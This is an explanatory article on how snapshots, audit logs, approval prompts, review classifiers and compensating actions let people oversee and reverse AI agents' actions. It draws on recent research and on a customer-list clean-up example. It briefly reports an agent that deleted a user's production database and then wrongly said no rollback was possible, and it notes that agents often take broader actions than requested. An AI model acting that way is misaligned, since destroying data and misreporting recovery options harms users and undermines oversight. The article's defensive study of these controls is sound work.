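# Undo snapshots and audit logs for overseeing AI agents that make judgement calls

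## What snapshots and logs do when an agent has to use its judgement

People use audit logs to check what an AI agent has done, and undo snapshots to reverse the parts they reject. An *agent* is an AI model that acts through tools by running commands, editing records or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only writes replies. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a loop. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a request to another program. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the proposal and returns the result, which the model uses to propose its next step, and this repeats until the task ends. Each proposal is a *tool call*. Tool calls are a natural unit for oversight because they pass through the harness, which can log each one and save a copy of whatever the call is about to change.

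A *snapshot* is a saved copy of everything the agent can alter, such as files, database rows and settings, taken before a change so that someone can restore it. Restoring a snapshot is called a *rollback*. Not every tool call needs its own snapshot. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system for managing agents' state that places snapshots at chosen boundaries between calls, so one snapshot may cover several. An *audit log* is a time-ordered record of what the agent did, on whose authority and with what result, kept for people to review later.

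Snapshots and logs are much older than AI agents. They matter for agents because people give agents loosely worded tasks, which leave the agents to decide questions that nobody has settled for them.

### A customer list

Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to "clean up the customer list", which has 1,200 records. The agent merges 90 pairs of duplicate records, archives 50 customers it judges inactive and emails 8 customers to confirm an address. Each merge, archiving and email is one tool call, and all 148 calls succeed. The active list now has 1,060 records.

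The manager never specified what counts as a duplicate. It could be two records with the same email address, or two with the same name and phone number. The second definition would also match a mother and daughter who share an initial, a surname and a landline, or two branches of a company with one switchboard. She didn't specify what counts as inactive either. Twelve months without an order is a reasonable definition, but it is wrong for a customer who renews a contract every two years. Other choices are harder to spot. When two merged records held different addresses, the agent had to choose which to keep. It archived customers when it might have deleted them. It also took "clean up" to include writing to customers, which the manager may never have considered.

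Each of these is a *judgement call*, a choice the agent makes where its instructions allow more than one reasonable reading. A judgement call is *implicit* when nothing marks it as a choice, as probably all of these are. There are far fewer judgement calls than actions. One test for duplicates produced all 90 merges, so a reviewer who checks the merges one at a time may be reviewing the same decision 90 times.

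Better instructions would help only to a point. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a test of how agents handle requirements that users expect but don't state, gives the example of someone who asks for "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment and would still want emergency contacts to get through. Few people would think to mention that exception. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched eight people work with a spreadsheet agent. Three struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions, and their vague prompts left key decisions to the agent. Users can see some gaps in their instructions only after the agent has filled them. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes a tool that picks out an agent's decisions and shows them to the user, and one participant said it turned up "places where I had to make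 decisions that I didn't think about."

The agent could ask the user what they meant, but in practice it often doesn't. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on underspecified tasks, found that they seldom asked for clarification when users left constraints unstated. To measure what agents do instead, Ji and colleagues took 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, and wrote each in 32 wordings. The wordings varied how clearly the user stated the action, how exactly the user identified the target, and how far a mistake would spread. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong object or took a broader action than the job required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. These percentages don't estimate error rates in ordinary work, because only one wording of each job was the fully explicit baseline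 and the researchers had switched off all confirmation prompts. The more useful finding is that vague instructions mostly made the agents guess, and cues that a mistake would do wide damage barely made them less willing to act.

It also wouldn't be practical for the agent to ask about everything. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that many of an agent's assumptions arise at moments nobody can foresee while planning the task, and predicts that asking about each one would overburden the user.

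### What the two records are for

The manager can restore all 1,200 records from a snapshot taken before the first merge, but the snapshot will not help her much to find which of the 90 merges were mistakes. She can compare the old list with the new one and see that two records became one, but not what test the agent applied. She may read in the log that the agent merged two records because the name and phone number matched, and know at once what went wrong, but reading the log does not restore the daughter's record.

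A log that includes old values can also be used to restore them, so in practice snapshots and logs overlap. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OpenDev, that logs each file operation with the file's path, its previous contents and the time. This log covers only changes made through the agent's own file tools, so OpenDev also takes a snapshot at every step that modifies files. It stores the snapshots in a hidden repository separate from the user's, and a single undo command restores the changed files from there.

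Snapshots and logs together support a cycle of four steps: record, review, reverse, and make a rule. First, the harness saves the customer list before the agent touches it and logs each call, ideally with a decision note that names the open question, the interpretation the agent chose and the alternatives it rejected. The harness cannot do this afterwards. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and argues that a system cannot offer rollback, even in principle, unless it records the link between an action and its consequences at the time of acting. Later, the manager reviews the record and decides which interpretations she accepts. She then reverses the changes that rest on the ones she rejects, such as merges based on a shared phone number, and keeps the rest. Finally, she turns her verdict into a rule ("a shared name and phone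 number are not enough"), so that the agent has one fewer open question in next month's clean-up.

Letting an agent act first and reviewing its work later assumes that mistakes are easy to reverse. This approach is appealing partly because the obvious alternative, having a person approve each action, works badly when people approve nearly everything (Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code). But some mistakes can't be reversed. Although the manager can restore an archived customer in a moment, she can't recall the 8 emails, and as Vanlightly notes in *Remediation*, an email that its recipient has read can't be unread. The agent may have had permission to use both the archive tool and the email tool, but as Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?*, permission to call a tool does not establish whether a mistake with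 it can be undone.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that overseeing an agent requires taking part in its decisions as it makes them, rather than reviewing them afterwards. They built a spreadsheet agent that pauses at each consequential step for the user to inspect or correct, and tested it against a baseline agent with sixteen people. Participants caught errors that, in the researchers' judgement, a review of the finished sheet would have missed. This is a serious objection to reviewing finished results, where later choices obscure earlier ones. It is a weaker objection to reviewing a record of the choices themselves, and a sixteen-person comparison with a baseline agent can't settle how well a log built for that purpose would work. Their approach also requires the user to be present, which people often hope to avoid when they give an agent long or overnight tasks.

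### Older kinds of undo

Undo began as a convenience for people editing text. FRESS, a text system that Brown University started developing in 1968, kept a shadow version of each file so users could undo their last edit, and by the 1980s editors could undo a series of edits. Teitelman (1972), in *Automated programmering*, went further with a "programmer's assistant" for the Lisp programming language. It kept a history of everything the user typed, with the result and side effects of each command, and the user could undo one earlier command without undoing the later ones. This is *selective undo*, which the manager needs if her staff have spent the week entering new orders on the list. Teitelman saw that selective undo would still be worth having even if saving the entire state before every command took no computing resources.

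Databases needed a stricter method, because a crash halfway through a bank transfer could otherwise leave the money in neither account. They use a write-ahead log, which records each change before the database changes the data. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) lists what a log entry contains, including the time, the type of operation, the object, its old value and its new value. The system can use the old value to undo a change and the new value to redo it. Gray compares this with bookkeeping, where a bookkeeper who finds an error leaves the original entry in place, annotates it and adds a correcting entry. Gray also distinguished "real" actions that cannot be undone, such as a machine paying out cash, and proposed delaying them until the rest of the transaction was certain to go through.

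Some business processes run for hours or days, too long for a database to lock everything they touch. For these, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting the process into smaller transactions $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and giving each a compensating transaction $C_i$ that cancels its effect. The system then guarantees one of two histories. Either all the steps complete, or the process stops after some step $j$ and the compensations run backwards:

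$$T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1.$$

A compensation reverses a step's own effect rather than restoring the old value. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a step reserves an airline seat. To cancel it, the system must subtract one from the current number of reservations, because writing back the earlier number would erase every booking other customers had made in the meantime.

The closest precedent for using snapshots and logs together in this way is an undo system for an email server, described in *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003). It was designed to let the person running the server recover from mistakes such as a badly configured spam filter. Restoring a backup would remove the bad filter but also lose all the mail since. Instead, the operator rewinds the server's storage to a snapshot, repairs the filter, and replays the users' logged requests on the repaired server,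 which then delivers the mail the filter had wrongly thrown away. The log must hold what users asked for, not what the faulty server did, so a program in front of the server records each request before the server interprets it. Replay can also change messages that somebody has already read. The system compares the new output with a record of the old and, where they differ, usually puts an explanatory note in the user's mailbox. The log needed only modest storage, since Brown and Patterson estimated that one 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of it for 10,000 users. They did not test whether operators did better with the tool, leaving that to later work, and they did not try to unsend email across the Internet.

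### What an agent adds

In all of these systems, someone had worked out in advance how to reverse, or at least repair, each kind of action. Database entries have a fixed format, the programmer of a saga writes the compensations, and Brown and Patterson defined 13 kinds of mail request and wrote code to handle the inconsistencies each might cause. In *LogAct*, Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) explain why the standard recovery techniques fail for agents. An agent can write and run a new program, its next step depends on what the model produces next, and it may act on many services that other people are using and that no one can copy whole. If the agent merged customers with the database's own merge function, the vendor may supply a way to split them again. If it wrote a script that copied some fields across and deleted the leftovers, no inverse exists until someone writes it. Balakrishnan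 and colleagues propose having a model read the log and devise the compensating actions, and they accept that this can't guarantee a clean result.

Leaving the recovery to the agent that caused the damage would be risky. Vanlightly describes how an agent from the company Replit deleted a user's production database and then told him that a rollback was impossible. The user ran the rollback anyway and got his data back.

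The other difference is that people have to review the agent's choices as well as faults. A crashed database starts its recovery when it restarts, and an operator whose server is bouncing mail will hear about it. But when the agent merges the mother's record with the daughter's, the tool reports success. Nobody has a reason to undo the merge until the daughter calls, so someone has to look for such problems. What they find may not strictly be an error. A twelve-month test for inactivity suits one firm and not another, so the reviewer has to decide what the instruction ought to have meant.

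Teitelman's assistant had a small version of this problem. One of its features, "Do What I Mean", guessed what the user meant. If he typed DEFIN, it printed "=DEFINE" and carried on. If the guess would change his program, it showed him the correction first and made it if he didn't respond within an interval he had set. He could undo every correction. The guesses were mostly about spelling, with about five candidate words at a time in the session Teitelman measured in detail, and the user saw each guess as it happened. An agent that has settled on twelve months doesn't report that choice unless someone has built it to.

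## Choosing which actions may run first and be reviewed later

A reviewer can later reverse only some of an agent's actions, so whoever sets up the agent has to decide before it starts which actions run at once, which wait and which need a person's permission.

### Sorting actions by how to undo them

*Revisable by Design* (2026) gives the basic distinctions in algebraic form. An action $a$ is reversible if some inverse action $a^{-1}$ returns the world exactly to its earlier state:

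$$\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id}.$$

Here exec means carrying out the action, and id is the operation that changes nothing. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can leave the world in an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no such further action exists, or if taking that further action would require too many resources.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact reversal: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever does the recovery must already have the authority to write that state back, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the changed state. They classified 536 tools that agents can call, and of the 203 that change anything, they labelled only 31 restorable in this sense.

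Adding the possibility of delay to their scheme gives four questions to ask about an action, in this order:

1. Does it only read? Then it can run.
2. Can a snapshot restore the earlier state, under all three conditions? Then the harness takes the snapshot, confirms that it exists and runs the action.
3. Can a compensating action cancel the effect at a known and acceptable cost? Then it can run too, within a budget that a person has set beforehand.
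4. Can it wait? The agent can write a draft instead of sending a message, hide a record instead of erasing it (a *soft delete*), or queue a payment for a holding period during which someone can cancel it.

If the answer to all four is no, the action is irreversible and a person should approve it first. The same goes for any tool that nobody has classified.

An agent that has read private data may leak it in its next web request. Once an agent has read anything, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless a person has listed the destination as safe.

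Delay helps because it separates the easily undone preparation from the final step, which is hard to undo. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classifies drafting an email or a regulatory filing as fully reversible, a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible, and an executed payment as irreversible. An agent that queues forty payments to suppliers has done nearly all the work, and a person can still cancel a wrong one before it is sent.

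### The customer list, sorted

How the manager should sort her agent's actions depends on where she keeps the list. If it is in the firm's own database, a snapshot covers the 90 merges and the 50 archivings. But many firms rent their customer database and can restore only what the vendor allows. *Merge records*, a help page from the vendor HubSpot, says that users cannot unmerge two records. To restore the daughter's record, the manager would have to delete the daughter's email address from the merged record, create a new record with it and fill in the rest from a copy saved beforehand. The copy also needs to include any fixed mailing lists the second record was on, because the merge removes it from them. Less Annoying CRM has an undo option, which according to its *Undoing a merge* restores both originals but leaves the merged record in place. A merge is therefore compensable but not exactly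 reversible in either product, and the repair is much more work in HubSpot.

Archiving is simpler to undo, since she only has to unarchive the customer. If the agent had deleted the 50 customers instead, whether she could restore them would depend partly on the kind of deletion. HubSpot's *Restore deleted records* describes a recycle bin for ordinary deletions, but permanent deletions and those made under privacy law bypass it. Users also can't restore a contact whose email address now belongs to an active record, which could happen if a deleted customer signed up again.

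Researchers disagree about how to classify sent messages. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a mistaken notification as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi treat any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. The right classification seems to depend on the message. A second email can ask the 8 customers to ignore the first one. But if the agent had merged the mother's and daughter's records before sending the emails, it might well have sent the daughter her mother's address, and a second email couldn't take that back. The emails should therefore wait as drafts until someone has reviewed the merges.

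People won't always agree on these labels. In Waghmare and Sufi's study, one of the two researchers re-rated 148 of the tools with the help of AI suggestions. He matched the original label for 75 and chose a stricter one for 67. Some of the differences depended on whether an outsider might have noticed the change, or on who would be able to do the recovery. *POLAR* (2026) automates part of the labelling by searching for a way to undo or compensate for each call. A call with a known inverse can score up to 1, a call that needs compensation loses points for whatever the compensation fails to recover, and a call with an external side effect scores 0. These scores still depend on someone describing the tools correctly. Labelling an irreversible action reversible is the worse mistake, because it can lead to permanent loss, while the opposite mistake only adds an unnecessary prompt.

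*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is far below the share of irreversible tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry (115 of 536, or 21%), but the registry counts each tool once, however seldom agents use it. The 0.8% is a rough figure because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assigned the labels and judged each call in isolation, and because long coding jobs with many repeated file edits weigh heavily in the sample.

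Sorting actions into groups doesn't automatically reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks and counted 1,904 points at which the agent would have had to ask, nine more than under a simple rule that separates reading from writing. Their rules required a prompt for compensable actions as well as irreversible ones, and saved copies removed only one of those prompts. The number falls when someone has set up the snapshots and budgets that let actions in the middle groups run without asking.

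### What approval prompts catch

An *approval prompt* asks a person to allow one action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people read such prompts. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

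Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also had no project of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate needn't mean that anyone is careless. But the gap suggests that people engage more with a choice the agent has spelled out than with a single command. The manager would probably approve 90 separate merges, but she might well object to a plan to treat a shared name and phone number as proof of a duplicate.

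People did much better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised 18 actions by a simulated assistant, 7 of which went beyond the task. Those who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. They stopped a public post about the user's travels far more often than an unrequested call to the airport. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the action and the steps before it, they approved only 24.2%, but the median decision time rose from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds.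 A plain chronological log already brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the facts at all.

I'd be wrong to average these rates.

Bad actions were common in both experiments, and judging them was the participants' only task. Anthropic's testers were closer to the position of someone using an agent, because they met one bad command among many routine ones while trying to get other work done.

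For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the respondents, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Many judged a request by whether they could undo the result, so Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether a rollback is available. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 105 partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

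People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's usage study, newer users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work. That may be right, but interruptions happen while the agent is running, so these figures don't measure how many people check the results afterwards.

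Companies have started handing most approvals to a second model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and a reviewing model judges any action that would cross the boundary. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route in 4 of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3, compared with 720 interruptions under manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues caution that people can mislead the reviewer and that it does not check actions inside the sandbox. An agent can still ruin a project there, so those 9,280 actions need snapshots.

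Classifiers also have trouble with loosely worded requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to "clean up old branches" may cover only the copies on the user's own machine. An agent that deletes the shared ones has made the same kind of guess as the manager's agent.

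Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes customers who set similar limits. An engineer checks each call by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager has stopped the classifier from approving messages to other people.

### Comparing the costs

Let $p$ be the chance that an action is wrong and $L$ the harm it does if nobody stops or repairs it. Suppose a person approves every action, at a cost of $c$ per prompt, and catches a share $h$ of the errors. The expected cost per action is

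$$C_{\text{ask}} = c + p(1-h)L.$$

If the agent runs first, monitoring costs $m$ per action, which pays for the snapshots, the log and the review. Reviewers detect a share $d$ of the errors. Each repair costs $k$ and undoes a share $r$ of the harm, so the expected cost is

$$C_{\text{run}} = m + pL(1-dr) + pdk.$$

This example for a merge uses Anthropic's 13.6% for $h$ and invented values for everything else: $p = 0.01$, $d = 0.8$, $r = 0.95$ and, in dollars, $L = 1{,}000$, $c = 0.10$, $m = 0.20$ and $k = 50$. Asking first costs $0.10 + 8.64 = 8.74$ dollars per merge, and running first costs $0.20 + 2.40 + 0.40 = 3.00$ dollars.

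For an email that nobody can recall, $r$ and $k$ are both zero. Running first then costs 10.20, and asking for approval still costs 8.74. Approval costs less only because it catches a few errors that running first would let through. Holding the email as a draft is much better. If a reviewer finds 80% of the bad drafts and stops them at no cost, the harm from those drafts disappears, and the cost falls to 2.20 plus the cost of the delay.

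The result for merges depends mostly on whether approval prevents more harm ($h$) than later review can remove ($dr$). The table varies $h$ and keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Source of the catch rate | $h$ | Cost of asking first | Share of errors review must detect for running first to be cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after 50 prompts | 0.05 | 9.60 | 7% |
| Anthropic, all testers | 0.136 | 8.74 | 16% |
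| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 0.45 | 5.60 | 51% |
| Yan, approval of each action | 0.596 | 4.14 | 67% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 0.758 | 2.52 | 85% |

With the best prompts, asking before an action runs is better than reviewing it afterwards, even for merges, unless reviewers are very good. No evidence supports the assumed detection rate of 80%, and how well people review an agent's work afterwards is a separate question.

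The formulas use average harm, and an average of 1,000 could mean that every error does 1,000 in harm, or that one error in a thousand does a million and the rest do none. A small firm might not survive the second case, so it has reason to require approval there even when running first is better on average. The formulas also leave out the harm from refusing good actions. In Yan's study, participants who had to approve each action let through only 94.1% of the required ones. When 99 actions in 100 are fine, such refusals can do more harm than the errors.

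Errors can also spread, as when the agent emails a customer based on a bad merge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a cost model in which the harm per unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that go unreviewed. When that harm starts at about a third of the cost of a review, the lowest-cost policy is to review about a fifth of the actions, but it would be to review none if errors didn't spread. However, the model assumes that every reviewed action is harmless, which is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%.

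Approval can also cover many actions at once. The manager could approve the test for duplicates instead of approving each of the 90 merges. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models where to place confirmations within a longer task. It counts only the user's time as a loss, and suggests that future work look at mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

Finally, a firm can use both methods. If reviewers also look at whatever gets past the first check, the cost becomes

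$$C_{\text{both}} = c + m + p(1-h)\,[L(1-dr) + dk].$$

With human approvers at $h = 0.136$, this comes to 2.72, slightly better than running first alone. With a classifier at $h = 0.89$ and a cent per check, it is 0.52. Both figures are probably optimistic, because errors that one check misses are likely to be harder for the next to catch, and Anthropic's 89% is for clearly dangerous commands rather than debatable merges.

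In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two more closely. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the proposed command there and gives a reviewing model a short report of what the command did. If the reviewer allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. This catches harm that isn't apparent from the text of a command. For example, `make clean` normally deletes temporary build files, but a project's settings can make it delete the source code. On a set of 682 coding tasks, 6.7% of Caper's runs ended in harm, against at least 14.8% for six existing systems. In a second test, with the harmful behaviour hidden inside the tools that the agent ran, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of the same tasks. The sandbox has no network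 access, because a rollback can't retrieve data that has left it. If a command tries to send something out, the connection fails, and Caper shows the reviewer the intended destination and the files the command had read.

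## Saving state and reversing what the agent did

How much a person can undo after an agent acts depends on what the harness saved beforehand. An agent can change files, programs it started, external services, and the conversation the model uses to choose its next step. Most methods save only some of these. Developers often call a snapshot a *checkpoint*, but checkpoints can save very different things. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) sorted 12 checkpoint systems for agents by what they restore. Some, including the one in the agent framework LangGraph, restore the conversation and the list of pending steps but leave files as they are. If the sales manager's agent ran on such a system, going back to a checkpoint would remove the merges from its conversation but leave all 90 in the customer list.

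### Copies of files

The simplest useful method is to copy files before the agent changes them. Coding agents often do this with Git, the program most software developers use to keep past versions of their work. Docker's *Snapshots* describes an agent that keeps its copies in a separate "shadow" Git store, so the developer's own history stays untouched. The agent saves a snapshot at the start or end of a turn if files have changed, and the user can go back one step or return to the state before the agent began. The store leaves out new files larger than 2 MiB and files the project's settings tell Git to ignore. Developers commonly have Git ignore local databases and files containing passwords, so an agent could ruin those and leave no copy to restore.

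In August, GitHub (2026) announced a change to which files a rollback affects in Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the terminal. Until then, Copilot had used Git to save the whole workspace before each prompt. Rewinding reversed everything since that point, including the effects of shell commands, but GitHub warned that it also wiped out the user's own edits and deleted any new files. Users couldn't undo a rewind, because it permanently removed the later snapshots. The new version works without Git and restores only files that Copilot changed. It skips any file that differs from what Copilot last wrote there, on the assumption that someone has edited it since. This protects the user's work but also leaves any mistakes the agent made in the skipped files.

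Both versions skip files over 10 MB and, as GitHub notes, save no file changes for a turn that alters more than 500 files. Users therefore can't rewind an agent's most sweeping changes.

*TenonAgent* (2026) sets out conditions under which copies of files are enough on their own. Each action must run as a fresh process and finish completely before the next one starts. Anything that later actions need must be in designated folders, and the harness must keep the conversation elsewhere. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often recovery works when nothing beyond the files and conversation is restored. It replayed recorded runs of tasks that agents had completed, crashed each run at a random point and restored it. Restoring the conversation and files gave a correct result in every code-repair task. In a broader set of terminal tasks, it worked in 28% of runs with one agent and 42%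 with another, because many of those tasks depended on a program running in the background. Restoring the conversation alone worked in 8% to 13% of runs.

### Copy-on-write file systems

Git has to read a file to copy it, which is slow for large folders. A *copy-on-write* file system, such as ZFS or Btrfs, avoids most of that work. When a program changes a file, the file system writes the new data elsewhere on the disk and leaves the old data in place. To take a snapshot, it only has to record which pieces of data are current, and the snapshot takes up extra space only as files change. Wu, Chang and colleagues found that a ZFS snapshot took at most about 22 milliseconds, even after a program had created a thousand small files or modified 100 MB.

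These snapshots cover every file in the file system, regardless of its size or which program changed it, so they capture changes that the Git-based methods miss. But a full restore returns everyone's files to the same moment, as the old Copilot did. It also does not affect running programs or outside services.

### Running programs

Programs keep much of their working data in memory, so restoring files without the programs that use them can cause serious errors. Suppose the manager's list is a file on her own computer, and the agent has loaded it into a running program to compare names. If she restores the file but leaves the program running, the program still has the merged records in memory and may write them back the next time it saves. Columbia DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), a tool for saving terminal sessions, captures background jobs and command-line settings as well as files.

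*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files and memory together, because both must come from the same moment. The system waits until the agent has finished an action, then freezes the file-system layer that holds recent changes, adds an empty layer on top for new ones, and makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process. The duplicate is quick to make because it shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. To roll back, DeltaBox switches to the earlier layers, creates a new process from the frozen duplicate, and lets it run only once the files match.

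The method is fast because little changes between steps. In the runs that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step altered about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the stored files. Saving took 10.83 milliseconds, all while the agent was waiting for the model's reply, and rolling back took 1.86 milliseconds. Of two existing systems that save a whole virtual machine, one took 840 milliseconds to save and 644 to restore, and the other took 1,072 and 425.

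Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for training and search, where an agent goes back and tries again many times. Someone who reverses an agent's work once a month can wait a second for the reversal. The overhead of saving state matters more to her, because saving happens throughout every task, whether or not anything goes wrong.

DeltaBox restores only what is inside the sandbox. For a write to a remote database, it relies on the database's own transactions, on delaying the write or on a compensating action.

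### Databases and other outside services

Some databases can save and restore their own state. *Planarian* mentions Neon, which can make a copy-on-write branch of a database, and Dolt, which lets users revert, branch and merge data much as Git does with files. If the customer list were in Dolt, the agent could clean it up on a branch while the staff went on using the main copy, and the manager could merge the branch once she was satisfied. A branch covers every change to the data, however the agent made it, but nothing outside that database. A firm also can't use branches if it rents its customer software from a vendor that doesn't offer them.

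For other services, undoing a change requires a compensating action. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built a recovery layer that works from a log of tool calls. A developer pairs each tool with one that cancels it, such as `book_flight` with `cancel_flight`, in the agent's settings or the tool's own definition. If nobody has declared a pair, a model looks for one. When a call fails, the software retries it if the fault seems temporary and then looks for an alternative tool. If that fails too, it runs the cancelling tool for each logged call, from latest to earliest, using details from the logged results such as a booking's confirmation number.

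In one test by Perera and colleagues, an agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking is set up to fail and the agent must then cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with one model and in none of three with GPT-5.4, which they had chosen for its stronger reasoning. An ordinary agent with written instructions on recovery failed all six runs. Three runs per model are too few to rank the methods, and RAC might have done better if a developer, rather than a model, had paired each tool with the one that cancels it. I still wouldn't assume that an agent can reliably cancel earlier bookings when a later one fails.

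Automatic compensation can also run when it isn't needed. An earlier system, SagaLLM, has a model plan the whole task in advance, including how to cancel each step. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code before they could run it. When they removed its retry limits, it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations on one scheduling task before giving up.

Even when a compensation is correct, other services can see the original change until the compensation runs. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) points out this gap, during which a salesperson might phone the wrong customer. The agent also may not know what needs compensating. If the reply to a booking request gets lost, the agent receives an error although the airline has made the booking. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) therefore warns against treating an error message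 as proof that a remote call had no effect.

A more basic weakness is that RAC treats a call as having changed nothing if it can't find a tool to cancel it. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. After the manager's agent had emailed 8 customers, RAC could complete a rollback without reporting that the customers still had the emails.

Only 27 of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* examined had a rollback mechanism of any kind.

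### Restoring both sides together

Suppose the manager's agent merges entries in the customer list, which is in a remote database, and keeps a report of the merges on her computer. If she restores only the computer or only the database, the report will be wrong. Restoring only the computer returns the report to a version that lists no merges, while the database still contains all 90. Restoring only the database leaves a report that lists merges that have been undone.

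*Planarian* describes a system that restores the two together. The agent's local work happens in a sandbox. Its calls to remote services go through a *proxy*, a program that sits between the agent and the service and records how to reverse each call. To take a snapshot, Planarian does the following:

1. It waits for calls in progress to finish and holds back new ones.
2. It freezes the programs in the sandbox.
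3. It saves their memory and takes a ZFS snapshot of the files.
4. It notes the current position in the sequence of remote calls, for instance that call 40 was the latest.
5. It lets the programs continue.

If any part of the saving fails, Planarian doesn't treat the result as a valid snapshot.

Suppose the agent then makes calls 41, 42 and 43, and the manager wants to undo them. Planarian stops the sandbox and runs the compensating actions for calls 43, 42 and 41, in that order. It then restores the files before restarting the programs from their saved memory, so the programs never run against a half-restored state. It leaves the agent's conversation intact but adds a note about the rollback, describing the restored state and what went wrong after that point. Without the note, the agent might carry on as if the merges were still in place.

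The proxy refuses any call it can't make reversible. If call 42 sent an email, no rollback could fully restore the state after call 40 or at any earlier snapshot. RAC would let the email through and leave it out of the rollback. Refusing the email is safer, but it would stop the agent from ever sending one through the proxy, which many users wouldn't accept. A harness could instead ask a person to approve the email and warn them that rolling back to an earlier snapshot will no longer undo everything.

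### Reversing a merge, row by row

So far, Planarian's proxy can make only one kind of remote call reversible: database changes made through SQL, the standard language for querying and editing databases. The proxy adds a step before each change to copy the rows that are about to change, and a step afterwards to record the affected rows' keys, which are the numbers or codes that identify them.

To merge the daughter's record, number 102, into her mother's, number 101, the agent might make three changes. It deletes the daughter's record, puts the daughter's email address on the mother's record, and adds a line to a history table to record that 102 is now part of 101.

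| The agent's change | Saved before the change | Key recorded after it | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete record 102 | The whole of row 102 | 102 | Insert the saved row |
| Update the email address in record 101 | The whole of row 101, with the mother's address | 101 | Write the saved row back |
| Insert a line in the history table | Nothing, as the row doesn't exist yet | 5001 | Delete row 5001 |

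The proxy needs the recorded key to identify the row to delete when undoing the insertion, because the database may not assign the number 5001 until it adds the row.

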